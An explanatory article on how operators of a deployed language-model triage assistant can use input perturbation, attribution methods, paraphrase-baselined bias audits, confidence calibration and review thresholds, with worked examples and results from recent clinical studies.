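# What Input Perturbation, Confidence Elicitation, Probing and Sparse Autoencoders Can and Cannot Tell Practitioners About a Deployed Model

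## What can an operator observe in a deployed model, and what do the four methods do?

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue a text. It is deployed once it handles real requests inside a product, such as requests to answer questions, draft letters or sort documents. The operator, who runs the product, needs to know what the answers depend on, when an answer is likely to be wrong, what information the model holds internally, and what to do about a fault. A benchmark score leaves these questions open, but four families of methods offer evidence. Input perturbation edits the input text and compares the outputs. Confidence elicitation obtains an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Probing trains a small classifier on the numbers inside the model, and sparse autoencoders break those numbers down into parts that a person can try to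 name.

Suppose a clinic lets patients write to their doctors through a web portal, and an assistant built on a language model labels each message urgent or not urgent so that staff can open the urgent ones first. Real clinics have the same need. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that portal messages are short, informal and full of errors, and that a busy practice cannot read each one in time. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors also tend to read messages in the order they appear, so a label that moves a message up the list changes who gets an answer first.

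Suppose a patient writes, "Tightness in my chest since this morning and my left arm feels odd. Should I take another blood pressure tablet?" The model receives this as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-5 has about 200,000 tokens. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two and the question mark is a separate token.

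The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every list with information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the message above, "urgent" might get 0.83 and "not" 0.16, with the rest spread over all other tokens. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

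Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The probability of "urgent" is then conditional on that reasoning, and a second run that reasons differently may give a different probability.

### What changes once a model is in use

Unlike someone who builds a benchmark, the operator of the triage assistant doesn't choose the questions or know the answers. Patients write about whatever troubles them, sometimes on behalf of a child, sometimes about a drug that came on the market last month. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the data used to build or test a method and the data it is applied to in use.

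Correct answers are also scarce. Gatto and colleagues know of no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine, and clinicians of different specialties and experience disagree about what counts as urgent. For one part of their dataset, they had clinicians compare every pair of messages within each of two 30-message inboxes, 870 pairs in all. For the rest, they inferred urgency from a clinician's reply. Advice to go to the emergency department put a message at the top of a six-level scale, and advice on self-care put it near the bottom. An operator could label messages the same way, but only after somebody had answered them, and a message that the assistant wrongly put at the back of the queue may wait two or three working days for a reply.

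The cases that matter most are also rare. Critical emergencies are far less common in portal messages than in an emergency department. If one message in 200 is urgent, a clinician who reviews a random 1,000 will find about five urgent messages, too few to estimate reliably how often the assistant misses them.

The deployed model may also change. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model have failed since 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Both companies tell customers to test the replacement before they switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey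 of interpretability research, points out that when a model keeps learning after release, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot rather than the model that is running. Evaluations of the old model also stop describing the running one when a company replaces it. Any tool fitted to the old model's activations becomes unreliable too, because the new model's activations may not represent the same things.

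### Levels of access

How much of this an operator can see depends mostly on whether the operator rents the model or runs it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for levels of access from security and software testing. With black-box access, a person can design and send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, so a person can also inspect the weights (the numbers that training fixed and that determine every calculation), the activations and the gradients (how much the output would change if each number changed slightly), and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between. The most common one for an operator is a black-box service that also returns token probabilities.

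OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents such an option. The service returns the logarithm of the probability of each output token and, on request, up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. (A log probability of −1.02 corresponds to about 36 percent.) But fewer of the strongest models now offer this option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to drop it from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol they cannot turn the reasoning off. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna still allows it. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why log probabilities had vanished after Gemini 2.5 and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Mindful Modeler lists Claude among the models that provide none.

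An operator with plain black-box access can use input perturbation and two kinds of confidence elicitation: asking the model to state its confidence as a number and comparing its repeated answers. Access to token probabilities allows a third kind, reading the model's probability for its own label. It also makes perturbation more sensitive, because the operator can see an edit lower the probability of "urgent" from 0.83 to 0.55 even though the label stays the same. Probes and sparse autoencoders need the model's activations, which in practice means white-box access.

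An operator who rents a frontier model cannot use probing or sparse autoencoders unless the provider cooperates. The provider could, for example, grant what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. Otherwise the operator needs a model with open weights. Renting also limits how an operator can repair a model. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will accept no new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning service.

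### The four methods

**Input perturbation.** The operator changes, removes or rewords one part of the message and runs the model again. For example, the operator might replace "chest" with "knee", delete "since this morning", change the patient's age from 34 to 74, or add a few typing errors. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of messages whose label changes after a given edit. Attribution methods build on this idea by scoring how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

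An operator uses **confidence elicitation** to get a number for how far to trust a particular label. The operator can ask for one in the prompt ("How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that this label is correct?"), read the probability of the token "urgent", or have the model label the same message ten times and count how often the answers agree. Such numbers are calibrated if they match the share of labels that are correct.

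**Probing.** The operator collects messages labeled for a property, such as whether the patient mentions chest pain, runs them through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. The operator then trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the property from the activations, and tests it on messages not used in training. Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example with three numbers instead of thousands. If activations from texts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list defines a direction, and a new activation that points roughly the same way is a sign that the text is about cats.

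**Sparse autoencoders.** Unlike a probe, which finds only the property for which somebody supplied labels, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at once. Each feature is a direction, like the cat direction, but nobody chose it in advance. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "cardiac symptoms". The operator can then look up which features were active when the assistant labelled a particular message.

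Both white-box methods yield directions, which an operator can add to the activations or remove from them while the model runs. This is called *steering*.

### Dependence, presence and use

Any of these methods might lead a practitioner to conclude that "the assistant picks up on chest pain," which can mean at least three things. It may mean that the output depends on the mention of chest pain in the input, so that removing it from the message changes the label. It may mean that the information is present inside the model, so that someone who had the activations but not the message could work out that the message mentions chest pain. Or it may mean that the model uses the information, as represented in those activations, to produce the label.

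Dependence and presence together do not amount to use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to show this by hand. The network takes three digits, i, j and k, and has three internal units. The left unit holds i + j, the middle one holds i + j + k, and the right one holds a copy of k. The output is the value of the middle unit, and the other two units don't affect it. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9.

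Changing the last digit from 4 to 7 changes the output to 12, so the output depends on k. A probe on the right-hand unit recovers k perfectly, so that unit encodes k. But setting that unit to zero, or to a million, doesn't change the output, because the network uses k through the middle unit instead.

A language model can encode a great deal of information that it doesn't use. A probe might be able to read the patient's likely age, native language and mood from the assistant's activations, even if none of these affects the label. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), this can happen because the probe is trained on the activations of a model that has already been trained, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to what the model does next.

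Testing whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing those activations while keeping the input text the same. Huang's lecture slides, *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, describe a model that answers whether an item at $5.87 costs between $10.20 and $18.70. The correct answer is no, because the price is below the lower limit. A probe can check whether the activations encode how the price compares with that limit. To test whether the model uses that comparison, the researcher runs another prompt in which the price is above the lower limit, copies the relevant activations into the original run, and checks whether the answer changes from no to yes. If it does, the model was using the information in those activations.

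Input perturbation tests dependence directly. It does not show how the model gets from the word to the label, and Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in quite different ways. Probing tests presence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's success only as a hypothesis about what the model uses, to be confirmed by intervention or other methods. A sparse autoencoder on its own also tests only presence, since a feature that activates on cardiac messages shows that the information is in the activations. To test use, the operator can switch the feature off and check whether the label changes. Confidence elicitation does not test dependence, presence or use. It bears on whether the label is right, and a model can give the right label with high confidence for reasons the operator would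 not accept.

### Counting errors

Somebody has to score the results of all four methods, and the choice of score matters a good deal when urgent messages are rare. Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is nearly useless here because if 50 messages in 1,000 are urgent, an assistant that labels everything "not urgent" is 95 percent accurate. Suppose instead that the assistant sorts those 1,000 messages like this.

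| | Labelled urgent | Labelled not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really urgent** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Really not urgent** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of urgent messages that the assistant catches, 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false negative rate is the share that it misses, 10 of 50, or 20 percent, so the two always add up to 100 percent. The false positive rate is the share of non-urgent messages that it wrongly flags, 95 of 950, or 10 percent. A nurse opens the flagged messages, and precision is the share of them that are urgent, 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.

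These figures all assume a yes-or-no label. A token probability, a stated confidence or a probe's output is a score, so the operator must pick a threshold above which a message counts as urgent. A lower threshold raises recall and lets in more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random urgent message scores higher than a random non-urgent one, with ties counting half. If two urgent messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-urgent ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the urgent message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

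AUROC does not account for how rare urgent messages are, which matters for triage. If the assistant's recall stays at 80 percent and its false positive rate at 10 percent, but only 50 of 10,000 messages are urgent, it correctly flags 40 urgent messages and raises 995 false alarms. Precision drops from 30 percent to about 4 percent, while AUROC stays the same.

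## Which parts of the input change the model's answer?

An operator has two reasons to edit inputs and rerun the model. After a complaint about one message, the operator wants to know which words produced its label. In an audit, the operator wants to know whether one factor, such as the patient's gender, changes the labels of many messages. The edits look alike, but the calculations and typical mistakes differ.

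### Scoring the parts of one message

The simplest attribution method is *leave-one-out*. The operator deletes one part of the message at a time, a word or a phrase, and records how far the probability of "urgent" falls:

score of part i = P(urgent | whole message) − P(urgent | message without part i)

Testing a message with n parts takes n + 1 calls to the model, one for the whole message and one for each deletion. If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the operator must run each version many times and use the share of runs that return "urgent", which multiplies the cost.

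Leave-one-out fails when two parts of the message are each enough for the label. Suppose the assistant responds to a nurse's note like this.

| The note mentions | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Chest pain and low blood pressure | 0.95 |
| Chest pain only | 0.95 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

When a note mentions both "chest pain" and "low blood pressure", deleting either phrase alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so each phrase scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. An operator who read only these scores would conclude that the assistant ignores both phrases, although deleting them together would lower the probability by 0.90.

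*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake. The operator starts from an empty message, adds the parts back one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes when its turn comes. If v(S) is the probability of "urgent" when the message contains only the parts in the set S, then

value of part i = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

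The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. Two phrases have only two orders. If "chest pain" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 and contributes 0.90. If it comes second, "low blood pressure" has already raised the probability, so "chest pain" contributes 0. The average is 0.45 for each phrase. The two values add up to 0.90, the difference in probability between the full note and the empty one. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

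A value of 0.45 is still easy to misread, because no single deletion lowers the probability by 0.45. Deleting "chest pain" changes nothing in this note but would lower the probability by 0.90 in a note without low blood pressure. The operator can learn more from the four-row table than from either set of scores, and the table is easy to build for a handful of phrases.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model with a simple sum. The operator makes many versions of the message with random parts missing, then finds the base value b and the weights w, one for each part, that minimize

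Σ over versions k of π(k) × [ P(urgent | version k) − b − sum of the weights of the parts present in k ]²

The weights are the phrases' scores. The factor π(k) sets how much version k counts, and LIME sets it higher for versions closer to the original. In the example, counting all four versions equally gives each phrase a score of 0.45, the same as its Shapley value. If the version without either phrase counts a tenth as much as the others, each score falls to 0.14. If that version doesn't count at all, both scores fall to 0. A LIME score therefore depends partly on the choice of π, which many users never check.

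LIME's default setting also requires a lot of computation. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that it uses thousands of altered versions of the text, however short the text is, and that five or ten versions per part of the text can give good results.

| Method | Calls for n parts | 10 phrases | 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | 61 |
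| LIME, ten versions per part | 10n | 100 | 600 |
| Shapley values, 50 random orders | 50(n − 1) + 2 | 452 | 2,952 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10¹⁸ |

### Broken text and unstable explanations

All three methods delete words, which often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. "Tightness in my chest since this morning" becomes "Tightness in my since this morning". LIME and Shapley values also need versions with most of the message deleted. If the probability of "urgent" then falls, the missing word may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to garbled text that no patient would send. Deleting whole phrases helps, as does replacing a word with another that fits, such as "chest" with "knee". But replacement measures only the effect of using "chest" rather than "knee".

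In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how stable leave-one-out explanations are under noise. They took 200 texts from each of three public datasets (two of film reviews, one of news), damaged or reworded each text in 18 ways, and checked whether the highest-scoring word stayed the same, making 64,800 comparisons across six models. For BERT and RoBERTa, small models of an older type that many companies still use as classifiers, the top word changed 47 percent of the time. For four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it changed 12.5 percent of the time. Random word deletion changed the top word most often, in 83 percent of cases for the older models and 20 percent for the newer ones. Synonyms and round-trip translation through German changed it in only 2 or 3 percent of cases for both groups.

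BERT kept the same label in 99 percent of cases, but its top word changed in nearly half. Zhang and colleagues report that this caused problems in their own applications, which sort personnel cases and screen for financial compliance. Auditors objected that correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

The comparison between model families is weaker than it looks. The newer models are at least 50 times larger, so size may explain the gap. RoBERTa kept its label after the deletions in 100 percent of cases on all three datasets. The study doesn't report accuracy, so that figure could have come from a classifier that gives nearly every text the same label. The published formula also compares the position of the top word, and deleting an earlier word shifts every later position by one, which could account for part of the 83 percent.

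An operator who plans to show nurses a highlighted word should therefore repeat the test on real messages by fixing a typo, recomputing the scores and checking whether the highlight moves. The larger models that did best in the study also take more computation to explain, 64 times as much as BERT for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 636 times as much for those with 70 billion. A highlight that never moves can still be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

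### Long records and written answers

Suppose the assistant also reads the patient's chart and writes a short summary for the nurse. The chart may run to thousands of words, and we can no longer track a single probability of "urgent". Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen, a framework for such cases.

To turn a written answer into a number, MExGen needs what they call a scalarizer. If the model returns probabilities, the operator can feed it the shortened chart and compute how likely it is to produce the original answer, averaged over the answer's L tokens:

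S = (1/L) × Σ over t of log p(token t of the original answer | earlier tokens of the answer, shortened chart)

If the model returns only text, the operator has it answer the changed input and measures how similar the new answer is to the original, for instance by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these text-only measures give explanations close to those based on probabilities, which is useful to anyone renting a model that doesn't return probabilities.

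A deletion can make the answer less similar to the old one without making it less correct. In their illustration, a model is asked where the singer Beyoncé was born, reads a short biography and answers that she "was born and raised in Houston". After a deletion, it answers that she was born in Houston. This answer is as good as the first, but the similarity score drops from 1.0 to 0.4, so the deleted words appear important.

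MExGen reduces the number of calls by scoring paragraphs first, splitting only the most important ones into sentences, and then continuing to phrases and words. For a chart of ten paragraphs, each with ten sentences of 20 words, leave-one-out on every word needs 2,001 calls. Scoring the ten paragraphs, then the ten sentences in the top paragraph, then the 20 words in the top sentence needs 41. In tests on summaries and question answering, the parts that MExGen scored highly had more effect on the output than the parts chosen by rival methods, including asking a language model to explain its own output.

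The shortcut can miss relevant text when a chart repeats information, as charts often do. If two paragraphs both record the chest pain, leave-one-out may score both near zero, and the search then never tests the text within them. LIME and Shapley values are less likely to miss the repeated text, provided they sometimes remove both paragraphs at once.

### Changing one factor across many messages

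To test a single factor, an operator makes a *counterfactual edit* to each of many messages, changing only that factor, and computes the flip rate. This takes 2N calls for N messages. Researchers have used this design for years to look for bias.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily input perturbation misleads. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding any in which gender matters clinically. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family each question with and without the gendered words swapped. Swapping them changed the answer for 14.9 percent of the questions, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it for 14.1 percent. The gap is about seven questions, well within chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9 percent would have looked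 like serious gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often, but the gender swap had slightly more effect than the paraphrase, changing 7.4 percent of answers compared with 6.0 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 26 (p = 0.038). The model probably does react to gender a little, but rewording alone would account for most of the 7.4 percent.

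Either way, a model that changes one diagnosis in seven when somebody rewords a sentence is unreliable for everyone. But the remedy is different, because removing gender from the input would do little for the smaller model.

### Why an edit brings its wording with it

Changing the patient's gender in a prompt also changes other properties of the text. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the tokens, how common they are in the training text and how they fit with their neighbors. Adding the line "Gender: female" changes the same fact but has different side effects. Researchers in causal inference call this a compound treatment, and Yang and colleagues argue that "the effect of gender" has no single value until someone specifies the wording.

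Some edits change a question's content as well as its wording. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions and found that 20.3 percent of 5,400 answers differed from the answer without a prefix. If the question gave no age, their code filled in 45, even for a case about a newborn. One question was about the statistics of a research study and had no patient. The 20.3 percent includes any changes that an odd opening sentence would have caused, whatever it said.

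A paraphrase works somewhat like a placebo in a drug trial, because it changes the wording and leaves the factor being tested alone. It has to change about as much text as the edit that changes the factor. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5 to 60 percent, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6 to 14 percent, although the meaning was supposed to stay the same. So they had GPT-5.2 rewrite each text, up to 50 times, until it changed about the same share of tokens as the edit. For a 58-token message in which the gender swap changes a single token, the matched paraphrase replaces "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

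### The MedPerturb results with a baseline

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark. MedPerturb had reported that changes of gender and style affect models more than they affect human experts. It contains 100 clinical texts, each with three yes-or-no questions: can the patient manage at home, should the patient come in, and does the patient need a test or referral? Four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain language or add colorful language. Yang and colleagues compared each edit with the matched paraphrase for each question, using two Llama models and five measures of change, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 tests.

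Only five of the 120 tests were significant. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 divided by 12, the number of combinations of edit and question. At that threshold, chance would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results, compared with about six at the usual threshold of 0.05. The five results are therefore probably real, but they aren't five separate findings. All of them concern colorful language and the smaller model, and four come from applying two closely related measures to the same two questions. Neither gender edit produced a significant result on any question for either model.

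Even the colorful result has a weakness, because that edit often rewrites more than half of the text and some of its paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the target, which makes the edit look stronger by comparison. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since half of those paraphrases reached at least 97 percent of the target.

In this test, gender edits changed the models' answers no more than paraphrases did, but that doesn't show that gender has no effect. With 100 texts, a small effect is easy to miss. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the clinical meaning, which inflates the baseline against which the gender edits are compared. The method does detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's.

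### Small shifts and their direction

The flip rate misses any change that stops short of the threshold, such as a fall in the probability of "urgent" from 0.95 to 0.85. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. With P and Q as the two sets of probabilities and M as their average,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The measure runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, and here it is about 0.02. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, such measures detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The difference was greatest when nearly all answers were the same, as they are for an assistant that labels most messages "not urgent". But the operator needs token probabilities to compute the measure.

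Neither the flip rate nor the divergence records direction. A paraphrase may push some messages up and others down, while a gender swap may push them all the same way at the same overall rate. To test for this, Yang and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and asked two Qwen models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They coded a swap to female as d = +1 and a swap to male as d = −1, and estimated β in

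change in log-odds of "professor" = β × d + error

Across 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.5 for both models, far larger than chance would produce. If a model gave "professor" a probability of 50 percent for a biography, a shift of that size would lower it to about 38 percent. Few biographies are so evenly balanced, so in the larger model the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. An auditor who counted only changed answers would have called the model practically unbiased. In triage, the same shift in probability would matter for messages near the threshold, where staff most need help.

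### Triage audits from autumn 2026

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from the MedPerturb team, used 6,232 clinical scenarios to compare five models with practicing physicians on the same three questions and kinds of edit as MedPerturb. To guard against edits that change the case itself, the researchers also separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2.

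The physicians' answers are a useful baseline for judging whether a model's reaction is medically reasonable, but they can't show which aspect of an edit caused it. The benchmark also has no condition that only paraphrases the text. Gender may not be the main cause. On the question of whether the patient should come in, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 82.8 percent to 59.6 percent when the gender was swapped and to 59.5 percent when it was removed. Qwen's fell from 92.7 percent to 79.1 and 76.8 percent. For each model, swapping and removing the gender lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, as one would expect if rewriting the text caused most of the drop. The finding that these models are less steady than physicians is well supported, but the claim that they are sensitive to gender in particular needs a paraphrase baseline.

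In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. The models assigned each child an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers then added one line of context, such as the family's insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore such information. The level changed in 5 percent of cases for a Qwen model the researchers had fine-tuned for triage, 16 percent for the same model without fine-tuning, and 41 percent for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

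They checked for random variation by running each of the ten models five times, and seven gave the same answers every time. They also added findings that should matter. When the extra line said that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model moved every case to a more urgent level, so it hadn't learned to ignore all additions. The audit lacks a neutral line, such as a remark about the color of the waiting room, to show how often adding any line at all changes the level.

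Their detailed results are a partial substitute, because they tested opposite values of most factors. For the Qwen model without fine-tuning, a line about stable housing changed 18.8 percent of urgency levels and a line about homelessness changed 18.2 percent. Stable housing moved nearly all of those cases toward less urgent, while homelessness moved most of them toward more urgent. The content of the line clearly had an effect, which shows in the direction of the changes but not in how often they occurred.

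Rerunning the same prompt, as Aljohani and colleagues did, is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues tried both baselines on MedPerturb. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than paraphrasing did.

However, a rerun can be a sufficient baseline when the result is negative, because a paraphrase baseline would normally only set a higher bar. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex either stated outright or suggested by a name. They compared each identity with a White man and also measured how often a model changed its answer when they reran the same prompt. Changing the identity altered the answer more often than a rerun did, but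 by a median of only half a percentage point. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a looser correction within a single model, and all six favored Black patients.

The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration. Young and Matthews also cite their earlier audit of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers in five commercial models. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers for other reasons.

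A reasonable gender audit of the triage assistant would run three versions of each message several times: the original, a copy with the gender swapped, and a matched paraphrase. With 1,000 messages and five runs per version, that is 15,000 calls. The operator would then count changes toward "urgent" and toward "not urgent" separately.

### Reasons and untested inputs

Suppose the audit finds that changing "he" to "she" in messages about chest pain lowers the probability of "urgent" by more than a paraphrase does. The model may have learned to attribute women's chest pain to anxiety, or it may have learned that heart attacks are rarer in younger women. It may also be responding to a phrase that is more common in women's messages and lowers the probability when it appears with "she". These explanations all fit the same outputs but call for different repairs. Further edits can narrow the list,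 for example by changing the patient's age to 75 to see whether the gap disappears. They can't settle which explanation is right, because they only test whether the answer depends on the edited text.

The results also cover only the edits someone thought to make. Testing one factor at a time can miss an effect that needs two, just as leave-one-out missed both phrases in the nurse's note, but 20 yes-or-no factors make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Aljohani and colleagues list combinations of factors as future work. The texts are only a sample too, drawn from exam questions, Reddit posts or the better-documented records of one hospital. A patient portal will receive messages unlike these, perhaps a daughter's description of her mother's symptoms in a mixture of two languages. The operator can write new edits for such messages once they appear in the logs, but the assistant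 will already have labelled them.

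## Can the model's confidence be used to decide which answers to trust?

Input perturbation shows what a label depends on, but not whether the label on a particular message is right. A confidence score might show that. If the assistant's confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong, staff could accept the high-confidence labels and read the rest of the messages themselves. Whether this works depends on where the score comes from, how well calibrated it is, and how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. People often confuse the last two properties.

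### Three ways to obtain confidence

Of the ways to measure a model's confidence, asking the model to state it, as a number or as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", takes the least computation because it needs only one call.

Reading the token probability is simple for a one-word label such as "urgent" but harder for longer answers. The operator has to average over many tokens, and the average mixes uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may assign nearly all its probability to one diagnosis but split it between two names for it, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the token "true".

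The third way is to run the model repeatedly on the same message and count how often it gives the same answer. If it answers "urgent" in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 0.8. This takes ten times as much compute as a single run, and ten runs are too few to separate high confidence from very high confidence. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering "urgent" on each run will do so in all ten runs about 60 percent of the time.

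Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, seven models' answers never varied, so counting agreement would have assigned full confidence to every answer those models gave, including the mistakes.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and the share of right answers, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The operator sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

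ECE = Σ over groups b of (answers in b / all answers) × | average confidence in b − share right in b |

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.09, all of it from overconfidence in the 0.9 group.

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time has an ECE of 0, the best possible score. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because every answer has the same score. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, the same as guessing. The first model has a worse ECE but a higher AUROC, 0.58.

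The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It depends on both properties and can be computed without grouping the answers. The first model scores 0.222 and the second 0.210, and lower is better, so the Brier score also favors the model that can't rank its answers. An operator who wants to know how well a model ranks its answers has to measure that separately.

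Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. If a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.5 and half with confidence 0.9, and is right 70 percent of the time in both cases, grouping the answers by confidence gives an ECE of 0.2. Putting them all in one group gives an ECE of 0, because the underconfidence in one half cancels the overconfidence in the other.

A model's confidence can also rank answers well while being far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Across the 87 conjectures analysed, its average forecast was 62 percent, but it settled nine, or 10 percent. The ECE was 0.51, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got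 by forecasting 50 percent every time.

Yet the forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75 percent and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with those 17. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, and they may behave differently from confidence in a finished answer.

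Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. In *temperature scaling*, the operator converts each confidence p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T fitted on labelled cases, and converts the result back. If answers given at 0.98 are right 82 percent of the time, a T of about 2.57 lowers 0.98 to 0.82 and 0.90 to 0.70. But the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it does not improve a confidence score that ranks them badly.

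### When to send a case to a person

Suppose the confidence p really is the chance that the label is right. If staff accept the label, the expected cost is the chance of an error times its cost, (1 − p) × C(error). If a nurse reviews the message instead, the cost is C(review), assuming for now that the nurse is always right. Review is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C(error) > C(review), which is the same as p < 1 − C(review) / C(error)

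If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the operator should send every case with confidence below 0.95 to a person. Accepting a label at 0.97 confidence costs 3 on average, which is less than the cost of a review, while accepting one at 0.90 costs 10.

If the nurse reviewing a message is wrong 2 percent of the time, the expected cost of a review is 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the threshold falls to 0.93. The cost of an error also depends on the label, so the rule matters mainly for messages labelled "not urgent". A wrong "not urgent" may leave a patient with a heart attack waiting for days, whereas a wrong "urgent" wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time on a message the nurse was going to open anyway.

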